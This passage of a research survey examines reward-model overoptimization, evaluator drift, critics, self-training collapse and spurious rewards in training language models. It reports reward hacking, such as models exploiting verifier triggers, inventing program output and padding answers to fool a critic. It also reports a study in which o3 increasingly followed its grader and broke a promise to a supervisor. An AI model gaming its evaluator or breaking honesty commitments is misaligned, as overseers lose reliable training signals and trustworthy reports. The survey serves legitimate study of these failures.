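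*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality.

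Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, addressed the amount of preference data, for which Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule. They prove, for a simplified model, that the largest possible true gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the limit on the KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't raise this limit. Increasing the data from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles log M, so it raises the limit by about 41%.

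In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and smaller proxies chose from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself only 57.1%. The experiments show strongly diminishing returns, but for that proxy they barely distinguish the predicted √log M from log M. The simplified model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, but the predicted pattern still appeared.

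### When all outputs score alike

A fixed evaluator can also stop being useful without giving any wrong output a high score. Suppose a judge scores a group of eight stories between 4 and 9 at the start of training, but after many rounds gives every story in a new group a 9. Each story's reward now equals the group average, so the model learns nothing from the group, even if some of the stories are clearly better. This is called saturation. If the scores still differ slightly by chance, GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

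Saturation can affect an accurate evaluator too. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a model wrote answers in groups of eight, and the reward for each answer was a judge's estimated probability that it was correct. In 57% of the groups, the answers were all right or all wrong, so those groups gave almost no usable signal. The remedy in this case is a different set of questions, whereas the scoring has to change if the outputs still differ in quality but their scores don't.

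*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this second case in creative writing and roleplay, using a 27-billion-parameter judge model to score the outputs of a 4-billion-parameter model. When the scoring stayed fixed, the scores of later outputs clustered in a narrow range. The criteria may have been too general to separate good responses from better ones, or the scale may have given different responses nearly the same score.

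Two methods with fixed criteria raised writing quality by 1.4 and 1.7 points out of 100 but lowered roleplay quality by about one point. Letting the criteria and scoring rules change every five training steps, while the judge model stayed the same, raised writing quality by 2.1 points and roleplay quality by 4.8. More varied scores were not enough to improve quality, since another method had the largest variance in its roleplay rewards but also lowered quality.

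Li, Chen and colleagues also trained a model using the final version of the changing rules from the start. Its roleplay score was 60.6, compared with 65.7 when the rules changed during training and 60.9 before any training. So the timing of the rules mattered as well as their content. The final rules may have been poorly suited to early outputs, since they were a response to problems that appeared later.

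### Frozen and updated critics

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared a frozen critic with one that kept learning. In their method, ECHO, a model first attempts a task and the environment scores the attempt. The critic, another language model, sees the attempt and its score and writes eight pieces of advice. The first model makes a new attempt with each piece, and the environment scores those attempts too. ECHO trains the critic to give advice that raises the score. The frozen version is the same, except that its critic isn't trained.

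The tasks were online shopping (WebShop), household chores described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld), and questions that require searching for evidence (DeepSearch). "No critic" means ordinary reinforcement learning.

| Model and task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, WebShop | 82.37 | 83.60 | 90.03 |
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 87.50 | 85.75 | 91.25 |
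| Qwen3-4B, SciWorld | 79.14 | 68.58 | 82.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, DeepSearch | 33.25 | 40.25 | 47.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 83.55 | 84.99 | 89.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 89.50 | 92.50 | 93.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SciWorld | 81.24 | 72.19 | 85.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSearch | 42.25 | 42.50 | 46.75 |

Freezing the critic lowered every score, by an average of 8.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 6.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. (The paper reports an average drop of 9.25 for Qwen3-4B, which doesn't match its own scores.) In three of the eight cases, using the frozen critic was worse than using no critic.

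Li, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to staleness. A model makes different mistakes as it improves, so advice suited to its early mistakes becomes less useful. They grouped failed attempts by cause and found that the common causes changed during training. On WebShop, the version with the frozen critic started well and then fell behind, which also fits this explanation.

However, the frozen critic never received the training that the updated one did, so part of the gap may arise simply because trained critics give better advice. Freezing a critic halfway through training would separate the two effects. The drop in performance from freezing the critic also doesn't closely follow how much the model's mistakes changed. The causes of failure shifted most clearly on WebShop and DeepSearch, but freezing the critic reduced performance by far the most on SciWorld, where early and late failures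 partly overlapped.

The critic wrote advice, while the environment supplied the score in both versions. The experiment therefore shows that fixed advice can become less useful or even harmful, but it doesn't test whether a fixed evaluation signal becomes unreliable.

### A frozen critic that kept its ranking

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) tested this and found that the frozen critic continued to work well. The critic is a network that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and estimates the probability that it is correct. It had learned from about 563,000 solutions that a program had compared with known answers. The researchers then froze it and used it as the only reward for training a model with 4 billion parameters. A solution earned 1 if its score, after a correction for length, exceeded a fixed cut-off, and 0 otherwise.

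After 300 steps, the model averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 40.0% before this training and 41.8% for a model trained with known answers. To test the critic, Li, Li and colleagues measured how often it scored a randomly chosen right solution higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In the two runs they checked, this rate changed by +0.001 and −0.006 per 100 steps, and neither trend was statistically significant over 310 steps.

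The cut-off was less stable than the ranking. At the start, the share of solutions accepted was 0.5 to 1.0 points higher than the share that were correct. By step 300 the difference had grown to between 4.5 and 5.4 points, because more wrong solutions passed the same cut-off.

This was a fairly mild test, since the model's accuracy on the training problems rose only from about 52% to between 53% and 54%. The critic had also learned from outputs of a model 100 steps further into training than the starting model. Because the ranking covered solutions to all problems together, the critic could do well by recognising which problems were hard. Given only the first 256 tokens of each solution, it ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones 95.8% of the time across all problems, but only 52.6% of the time among attempts at the same problem. With full-length solutions, the same-problem figure was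 about 84%, so the critic could judge individual attempts, but the test for a trend did not measure that ability separately.

The same critic failed when the reward encouraged a larger change. In one run, Li, Li and colleagues removed the cut-off and used the length-corrected score itself as the reward. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 21.2% to 29.2%, higher than training with known answers ever reached, and then fell to 16.2%. The model had learned to restate its answer, 68 times per solution on average, until it hit the length limit. The critic's ranking across all problems fell only from 96.8% to 93.2%, so a good overall ranking did not prevent the loss. With the cut-off, raising the score past the threshold adds no reward, so the model gains less from such habits.

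The judge in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* gave similar results over a shorter period. Its average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's true accuracy for all 100 steps, even as the model's answers changed.

### Programs that never change

Proof checkers and compilers are also fixed, and they don't become less reliable as a model improves. A proof checker without bugs rejects every invalid proof, so every acceptance rate in the formula for f is zero and the mix of outputs makes no difference. The same is true if an evaluator accepts every kind of wrong output equally often. The danger comes from unequal acceptance rates, as with the planted trigger words in the previous section.

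A program used as an evaluator is reliable only for the property it checks. Incorrect code can compile, so a model rewarded for code that compiles can get the full reward without solving the task.

Long training can make a small gap between the reward and the final test matter. In *R²PO* (2026), a program rewarded a model for including the markers that enclose its reasoning and its answer, but the final test allowed each marker only once. Late in training, the model began to write redundant reasoning blocks, and these errors became more frequent as training continued. The program's rule stayed the same throughout and had always allowed them.

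Whether an evaluation signal is fixed therefore matters less than whether the model can reach wrong outputs that score well, and whether the evaluator can still tell the model's current outputs apart. Changing the evaluator does not guarantee safety either. When Dash and colleagues let a model judge itself, training made the judge approve everything, whereas a fixed copy of the same judge did no damage.

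### Models that follow the grader

A model may also become more inclined to seek outputs that score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this at four stages of a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The study was a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research.

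A model that acts to satisfy its grader and one that acts on its developers' intentions behave alike when the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and the developers another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If both copies used the style their documents attributed to the grader, the grader was influencing their choices.

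On average across 14 coding tests, the model's answers favored the grader more at later stages of the run. The increase was clear in some tests, but the evidence was mixed in others. Changes were much smaller in conflicts between users, developers and European law, where no grader was involved.

They then tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although using it was the way to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

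| Stage of training | Grader wants the task finished, developers want honesty | Grader wants honesty, developers want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference made a difference of 16 points early in training and 78 points late. This suggests that the same gap in an evaluator may become more dangerous as training continues. Updating the evaluator would not necessarily stop the model from following the grader's preferences, because it can follow the new grader's too. The evidence comes from a single training run, and the models learned the preferences from invented documents, so it doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

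## Updating the evaluator, and how much outside checking is enough

When a fixed evaluator becomes outdated, the natural remedy is to update it, but an update can make it worse. Suppose a judge accepted 57 as an answer to the pencil question before an update and rejects it afterward. To know whether the update helped, a developer has to know which verdict is right. Asking either version doesn't help, because each repeats its own verdict. Another judge could break the tie, but the developer would need a reason to trust that judge, and checking it with yet another judge would raise the same problem.

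The regress has to stop at something the developer trusts without a further check. Methods for updating evaluators differ mainly in where they stop it:

| Source of correction | What it adds | What can still drift |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh human labels | People's judgements of the model's current outputs | People's own criteria, and errors they don't notice |
| External check | Results that training can't alter, such as a test run | Everything the check doesn't cover |
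| More computation on checking | Fewer random mistakes | Mistakes the evaluator makes every time |
| Another model | Different mistakes | Mistakes that both models share |
| The model's own labels | Better use of what the model already knows | Anything it consistently gets wrong |

Fresh human labels are the most direct answer because they cover what the model writes now. The judge in the previous section accepts every wrong solution ending with "I have checked this twice." At the start, a random sample of 100 outputs would contain about two such solutions, and a reviewer could easily miss the pattern. By the tenth round, a sample of the same size would contain about 24. A flaw therefore becomes easier to find as the model exploits it more, provided that people recognise the solutions as wrong.

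An external check needs no reviewer. In ECHO, the method with the updated critic, the environment's score showed whether new advice had helped.

### More checking by the same evaluator

Where no program can check the outputs, an evaluator can examine the same output many times. DeepSeekMath-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in November 2025, does this for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which Lean can't read. One model writes proofs, and a verifier lists the problems in each proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Human experts scored the first proofs. As the writer improved, its mistakes became harder to find in a single reading, so DeepSeek labelled new proofs by a longer procedure:

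1. The verifier examines the proof many times, independently.
2. Whenever it reports a problem, further runs check whether the problem is real.
3. If enough confirmed reports agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score.
4. If no run finds a real problem, the proof counts as correct. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts.
5. The verifier trains on these labels, so that it learns to find in one reading what previously took many.

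Suppose the verifier spots a particular gap in 30% of readings. At least one of eight readings will then spot it in 94% of cases (1 − 0.7⁸). But if the verifier also reports a false problem in 10% of readings of a correct proof, eight readings will produce at least one false alarm in 57% of cases. The second step is meant to remove these false alarms.

In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels completely replaced expert labels. With a lot of computation at test time, the final model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition. These scores reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the retrained verifier contributed. If the verifier misses the same kind of gap in every reading, the procedure labels the proof as correct and retraining reinforces the error.

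### Two models that label for each other

One model may catch mistakes that another makes every time. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models without an answer key. Each model writes 12 solutions to each question. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the other model's majority answer, and 0 otherwise. The models share no parameters, so neither can raise its reward just by making its own answers more uniform.

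Their theory simplifies each question to one right and one wrong answer. A model's own majority vote then locks in whichever answer starts above 50%. When two models label for each other, their starting probabilities p of the right answer add up:

both end up right if p_A + p_B > 1, and both wrong if p_A + p_B < 1.

Suppose model A starts at 70% accuracy and model B at 40%, and each model trains on the other's labels, which come from a vote among three solutions. A's vote is right 78% of the time, which raises B's accuracy, while B's vote is right only 35% of the time, which lowers A's. But at first B's accuracy rises about 2.5 times as fast as A's falls, so B's votes soon become mostly right as well, and both models converge on the right answer.

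The same rule can hurt a model. If B starts at 20%, the sum is only 90%, and both end up wrong, although A would have succeeded alone. Pairing works best when the models are strong on different questions. In an extreme example from the paper, A starts at 90% on half of the questions and 20% on the rest, and B does the reverse. Each would end with 50% accuracy alone, but both would reach 100% together.

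In the experiments, models with 3 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems. One model in each pair saw reworded versions of the questions. The table shows average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science:

| Model | Before training | Own majority vote | Other model's vote | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
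| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

On MATH-500, the two larger models finished training about 22 points above the same models trained on their own votes, because majority-vote training had collapsed by then. The scores in the main comparison evidently predate the collapse, when the lead on MATH-500 was 0.2 to 5.0 points. The 22 points therefore mostly measure how well pairing prevented collapse, rather than how much more the models learned.

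Across 12 runs, gains over majority voting were larger when the two models' majority answers agreed less often (a correlation of 0.88). At the end of training, two copies of the same model agreed on 79.8% of questions on average. For models from different families the figure was 68.4%, and it fell to 60.4% with reworded questions.

Updating both models helped too. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.8 when the 3-billion one served as a fixed source of labels, and 57.4 when both were trained.

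People still supplied the training questions and the text the models first learned from. Pairing may also help less with stronger models, given the correlated errors that Kim, Garg and colleagues found.

### Criteria written for current outputs

Another way to keep an evaluator current is to train it on the outputs it has to judge. In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), a rubric writer reads eight responses to the same prompt and writes weighted yes/no criteria meant to distinguish them. A frozen model then applies the criteria, and a response's score is the weighted share it meets. Each round trains the rubric writer on current responses from the model being trained, then trains that model on the new scores.

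Part of the rubric writer's reward measures how evenly each criterion divides the responses. If a share v of the responses meets the criterion, this part is v(1 − v). With eight responses, it is 0.25 when four meet the criterion, 0.11 when seven do, and 0 when all eight do. It doesn't depend on which responses are better, because reversing every verdict changes v to 1 − v and leaves the value the same, even though the worst response then ranks first.

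An outside ranking guides the rubric writer's training. The public dataset Nectar contains seven responses to each prompt, ranked from best to worst by GPT-4. The rubric writer is given only the model's current responses, but it receives a higher reward if its criteria also put the Nectar responses in GPT-4's order. The final check on the rubrics is therefore another model's judgment.

In practice, the ranking mattered less than we would expect from this argument. Averaged over six tests of judging, the rubric writer scored 37.8% before training, 58.1% after training with both rewards, 56.9% without the ranked responses, and 52.7% without the reward for dividing responses. A pretrained model probably already writes criteria that favour better responses, so training only had to make them better at telling responses apart. Ties also seem to have counted as failures, since the untrained rubric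 writer scored 36.4% on one set of two-way choices, which is below chance. Some of the gain may therefore come from breaking ties. The comparison used responses from a single version of the model, so it doesn't show whether the criteria would keep favouring better responses over many rounds without a ranking.

The study includes a control that ECHO's comparison of frozen and updated critics lacked. After one round, the rubric writer received more training, either on responses from the original model or on responses from the improved one. Training on the improved model's responses helped more, and further training on the original model's responses sometimes made the rubric writer worse. Extra training alone therefore can't explain the benefit of keeping an evaluator up to date.

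EvoRS, whose scoring rules change every five steps, also tests each change before adopting it. A designer model diagnoses a fault in the current rules and proposes several repairs. EvoRS then applies the old and new rules to the same recent outputs, and adopts a repair only if it corrects the faulty scores without disturbing the others. Removing the option to reject every repair lowered the roleplay score from 65.7 to 63.9, and removing the comparison between repairs lowered it to 62.5. But the designer's diagnosis determines which scores count as faulty, so this test can't catch a fault that the designer doesn't recognise.

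### A judge trained on its own scores

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) removes outside labels from the reward. Its model judges each response eight times against a rubric, each time giving its reasoning and a yes or no for every item. A copy of the model then reads each judgement and scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, following written criteria for good judging. That score is the only reward. After every training step, the copy receives the model's new parameters.

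The format of the score affected whether training improved accuracy. When the copy also answered yes or no, training raised the judge's share of yes verdicts from 73.0% to 79.1% and the reward from 0.465 to 0.698, but accuracy stayed at 73%. This looks like the early stage of what Dash and colleagues observed, a collapse into approving everything. With scores from 0 to 4, the share of yes verdicts stayed about level and accuracy rose from 72.4% to 78.7%. Saying yes more often no longer raised the reward directly, though Liu and colleagues don't claim that the new format removes every shortcut.

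The improvement didn't last. These are the results for a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult rubric items | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rubric items, same style | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| Professional tasks | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| Summaries (correlation with human ratings) | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |

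After step 130, the judge kept improving on the difficult items and got worse on everything else. To find the best point to stop, Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with human-verified labels. Every ten steps, they calculated

V = (A + 2(1 − e)) / 3,

where A is the judge's accuracy on the difficult items and e is the average error of the copy's scores as a fraction of the scale. The error counts double because training compares two scores, and both can be wrong.

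V peaked at 0.742 at step 130. Since A was 0.737, e must have been about 0.26, so even at that step the copy's scores were off by about one point out of four on average. The 95% interval for V ran from 0.685 to 0.797, which is too wide to identify the best step with confidence. The human labels still determined which version was kept, although they were not used in the reward.

Keeping the copy up to date clearly helped on the difficult items, where accuracy peaked at only 62.7% with a frozen copy. But a separate, fixed judge with 27 billion parameters reached 73.1%. It gave better results than the updated copy on RubricBench and the summaries, but worse on HealthBench. A stronger evaluator can therefore provide much of the benefit of updating.

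### How often to use an exact check

An exact evaluator may exist but take too many resources to use at every step. Egashira and colleagues tested how much a few exact checks help, using the arithmetic models they had trained with planted errors. At regular intervals, they replaced the flawed verifier with the exact one for a single training step.

When the flaw caused a plateau, using exact verdicts in one step out of ten was mostly enough. Accuracy rose late but no longer leveled off far too low. With the "python" flaw, which caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the decline, and preventing it took one in two. Over 500 steps of 256 solutions each, one in ten requires 12,800 exact verdicts and one in two requires 64,000.

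In most cases, the exact steps didn't remove the trigger. The models learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, and the flawed verifier still came to accept almost every wrong answer. From then on, the models learned only from the exact steps. A developer who looked only at the flawed verifier's error rate would have thought the remedy had failed.

The incentives help explain why preventing collapse takes more checking. A wrong solution with the trigger earns 1 on a flawed step and 0 on an exact one, so its average reward is 0.9 if every tenth step is exact and 0.5 if every second step is. Recovery also becomes harder with time. Once the model writes almost nothing but invented program output, nearly all its solutions fail the exact check, so it learns almost nothing from the exact steps.

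### How little real data prevents collapse

Outside information can also come as data instead of verdicts. Several reports in 2026 suggested that a tiny amount is enough. For example, Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves* stated that a single human-made data point can prevent collapse even if all the other training data is AI-generated.

The research behind these reports is much narrower. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) study exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the bell curve and the Poisson distribution, which is used to model counts. In each round, they fit the model to M points it generated and m points from outside. "One data point" therefore means one new outside point in every round. Marsili calls the process "simple and stylised" in a statement from ICTP, his research institute in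 Trieste.

Suppose a Poisson model represents the number of emails an office receives per minute, and the true average is 5. With no outside data, the model's average eventually reaches 0 and stays there, because a model that generates only zeros has only zeros to learn from. With m outside points per round, the average keeps fluctuating around 5. From the formula that Jangjoo and colleagues derive, its variance for large M is

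true average / (2m).

With one outside point per round, the model avoids collapse but isn't accurate. The variance is 2.5, so the model's average is typically off by about 1.6. Averaging two real observations would be equally precise. Because each round discards the old data, after 1,000 rounds the loop has lost nearly all the information in the 1,000 real observations it received.

The minimum also varies between their models. In a simple model of magnetism, a prior (an assumption that favours some parameter values) prevented collapse without any outside data, but the prior they tried in the Poisson model did not. They add that large neural networks have far more parameters than classical statistics assumes, so the results offer intuition about such networks rather than a rule for training them.

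Other studies find different minimums because they set different conditions. Turgeman and Tirer mix real and generated data in every round and fit a bell curve to the mixture. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and even a share that shrinks towards zero is enough if it shrinks slowly. However, a smaller share makes the estimated mean approach the true mean more slowly. For distributions over a fixed set of categories, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) shows that the model stays within a bounded region if the ratio of human to synthetic data exceeds a threshold. A smaller ratio might also work, since the result shows only that exceeding the threshold is sufficient.

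At the other extreme, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. The conditions for collapse also depend on how the real data arrives. Garg et al. (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, analyse regression with real labels that stay fixed, with new labels in every round, and with new labels for only some inputs, and find different conditions for each case.

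Amin, Babakniya and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, prove that a self-training procedure with a suitable way to select the useful part of the outside data can converge to an optimal model even if almost all of that data is poor. They build on boosting, which combines many rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into an accurate one by concentrating on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. In their experiments, models likewise improved more when labelling effort went to the hardest examples.

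### Why the amounts don't transfer

In the loop Jangjoo and colleagues study, the errors are random, so even the weak correction from one real data point per round keeps the model near the truth. A biased evaluator shifts the model in the same direction every round, and a weak correction can't offset that.

The one-number example of a verifier with a mistaken belief shows the difference. The truth is 0, the verifier's belief is 1, and each round moves the estimate 30% of the way towards that belief. Now suppose a share s of each round's data is real and bypasses the verifier. The estimate settles at

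0.3(1 − s) / (1 − 0.7(1 − s)).

| Real data in each round | Final error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.23 |

With 1% real data, the model keeps 97% of the verifier's error. If the evaluator moved the estimate less in each round, the same 1% would reduce that error more. The amount of real data needed therefore depends on the evaluator's bias and on how strongly training follows the evaluator. A developer can't determine either from a study of a different self-training loop.

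Data points also can't replace verdicts at a fixed ratio, because an exact verdict on a solution containing "python" directly removes the reward for a wrong answer, while adding a correct sum to the training data leaves that reward in place.

Using labels only to decide when to stop training requires far less information than correcting the judge's verdicts throughout training would. Liu and colleagues compared about 20 saved versions of their judge, and picking one of 20 takes at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. This helps to explain why 100 labelled prompts were useful in *RecurSE*, and why Shafayat and colleagues could choose a stopping point with known answers to 1% of their problems. But labels used this way only help to choose among the versions that training has produced, so they can't correct a mistake that all of those versions share.

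## Telling improvement from drift

Anyone who watches a self-training run without an answer key sees the average reward, but not the accuracy behind it. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of the right answers throughout, and the average reward rises from 52% to 60%. At least three different things could have happened:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 10% | 52% |
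| Later, if the answers improved | 71% | 10% | 60% |
| Later, if accuracy stayed the same | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Later, if the answers got worse | 40% | 47% | 60% |

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues say this ambiguity arises because an evaluator compresses many qualities of an output into one score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can therefore receive the same reward.

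### Signals that need no answer key

Developers can also measure how training changes the outputs. Suppose a model answers the pencil question with 33 half the time and with 57 the other half. One training run raises the share of 33 to 90%, and another raises the share of 57 to 90%. In both runs, the KL divergence, which measures distance from the starting model, is 0.37, and entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 as the answers become less varied. These measures show how much the model changed, but only someone who knows that the answer is 33 can tell which run improved it.

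Distance from the starting model is ambiguous in real runs too. When He and colleagues trained a model on majority votes, it moved only 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice as far with 512, where it collapsed. But successful training also moves a model, so a larger distance alone doesn't indicate collapse. The curves of Gao and colleagues could be used to estimate true reward from distance, but fitting them requires measurements of the true reward.

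Entropy doesn't reliably distinguish improvement from drift either. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on random rewards. Its entropy fell when they used the algorithm's usual limit on each update and rose when they removed it, and accuracy could improve in both cases. On harder training problems, lower entropy could also accompany a worse model.

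Longer outputs can mean a change of style or a breakdown. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on solutions from a stronger model, and it adopted that model's wordy style. The share of answers cut off at the limit of 2,048 tokens rose from 16.5% to 65.3%, and measured accuracy ended slightly lower. On competition problems with a limit of 8,192 tokens, the same method raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points. In other runs, which used majority votes as the reward, answers grew longer because the model repeated itself endlessly.

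Variety across questions is more informative than variety on one question. If a model gives the same final answer to almost every problem, as in the collapse that Shafayat and colleagues observed, something has clearly gone wrong. We know this only because different problems usually have different answers. Similarly, we can treat empty outputs and answers in the wrong language as warnings only because we already know something about what a good output looks like.

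Disagreement between evaluators can also reveal a problem. If the training judge's scores rise while a second judge's fall, at least one set of scores no longer tracks quality. The disagreement doesn't show which one, or whether the model got worse. In Zhang's experiment, for example, weaker program tests raised the reward but barely lowered the model's accuracy.

The majority-vote runs of Xu and colleagues show how little warning such signals may give. All three runs used the same questions in the same order, and all three ended in endless repetition, after one, two and three rounds. This is the run that collapsed after two:

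| Round | Solutions agreeing with the vote | Votes that were right | Test accuracy after the update | Test answers cut off after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 18.3% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 78% | 77.9% | 29.5% | 47.1% |
| 2 | 86% | 85.1% | 9.0% | 95.6% |

Agreement among the model's solutions, which can be measured without an answer key, was highest in the round that ruined the model. Each round's votes used solutions generated before that round's update, and the model was more accurate after the first round than at the start. Agreement therefore reflected the existing model's quality fairly well but did not predict the harm from the next update. The share of answers cut off was a warning sign, but it appeared in a round where accuracy rose by 11 points.

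In the run that collapsed after one round, 85.3% of the next round's votes were right, but only 34 of the 256 questions produced a majority because most outputs no longer contained an answer.

### The Model Collapse Step

He et al. propose using collapse as a measurement. A developer trains a model on its own majority votes and records the Model Collapse Step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%. A model that collapses later should gain more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers, so a short trial run could help a developer choose which model to train.

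Among seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, they collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. These runs used 1.19 billion tokens in total, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven with true answers. But the evidence is thin because the collapse steps form two widely separated groups. A strong correlation could come mostly from the difference between the groups, even if collapse time does little to rank the models within each.

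The paper's cost comparison states that the method requires no true answers, but its own definition contradicts this:

reward accuracy = share of solutions for which the vote's reward equals the true reward.

The true reward is 1 if a solution matches the correct answer and 0 otherwise. The trial run can train without an answer key, but calculating its reward accuracy requires one, so a developer without any answers can't use the Model Collapse Step as defined. For a developer who has the answers, it may still save computation. It may also require fewer answers, since 195 steps of 32 problems involve at most 6,240 problems, compared with about 17,000 in the full training set.

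The threshold is also reached very late. If the vote on a question is right, every reward for that question is right too, because solutions that match the vote earn 1 and the others earn 0. Reward accuracy can therefore fall below 1% only if the vote is wrong on more than 99% of questions. That is acceptable for a trial run that the developer will discard, but too late to save a run the developer wants to keep.

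A developer without reference answers can't treat a nearly perfect reward as proof of collapse, because He and colleagues' model also reached near-unanimous votes on 32 problems without collapsing. Identical answers to different questions would be a better sign, but the developer would first have to show that this sign ranks models in the same order as reference answers do.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

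When a model's accuracy rises on a test with known answers, the evaluation signal may not have caused the improvement. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, obtained the gains from random rewards that Gupta and Joshi's survey reports. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, for 300 steps with several different rewards.

| A solution earns 1 if | Gain in points |
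|---|---|
| it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it puts an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The gains from random and wrong rewards were mostly limited to Qwen models, and they shrank on newer questions. On the AIME 2024 competition, random rewards and wrong labels each raised the Qwen model's score by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for true answers. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, rewards that did not use true answers changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

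Part of the explanation is a habit the model already had. In 65% of its answers it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since no program was running. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. (One table in the paper gives 35.0%, but only 28.0% fits the overall accuracy.) Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this change alone would have raised the total to

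0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% = 59.5%,

which is about half of the observed gain.

Shao and colleagues then tested the habit directly by making the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. In the experiment by Egashira and colleagues, invented program output severely damaged a model's arithmetic. The value of the habit therefore depends on the model.

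To explain why random rewards would favour any habit, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much an update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a token at 85% can rise to 100%. In their account, this asymmetry strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable gain, though some runs improved by chance. The February 2026 revision of their paper presents clipping as the explanation, while the first version left the exact mechanism open.

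Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their repeated runs, the model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. They also calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is weaker evidence than the runs, because random effects tend to cancel out over many steps while a small bias adds up.

Their explanation is that strong models lose less from random rewards. If n of G solutions are right, the expected loss of useful signal is n(G − n)/G. With 16 solutions, this is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are right. But the same expression gives the entire useful signal that true rewards would have supplied, so random rewards lose all of it on average in both cases. The strong model loses less only because true rewards would have given it less signal. This may explain why strong models train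 more steadily on random rewards, but not why they improve.

Another possibility is that the models had already been trained on the test problems. Chen and colleagues report that *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found substantial contamination of Qwen's mathematics models with MATH-500 problems and suggested that random rewards bring out memorised solutions. The smaller gains on AIME 2025 fit this explanation.

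*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch a network from reasoning to recall. But it treats every question that changed from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it can't establish how much of the gain came from leaks.

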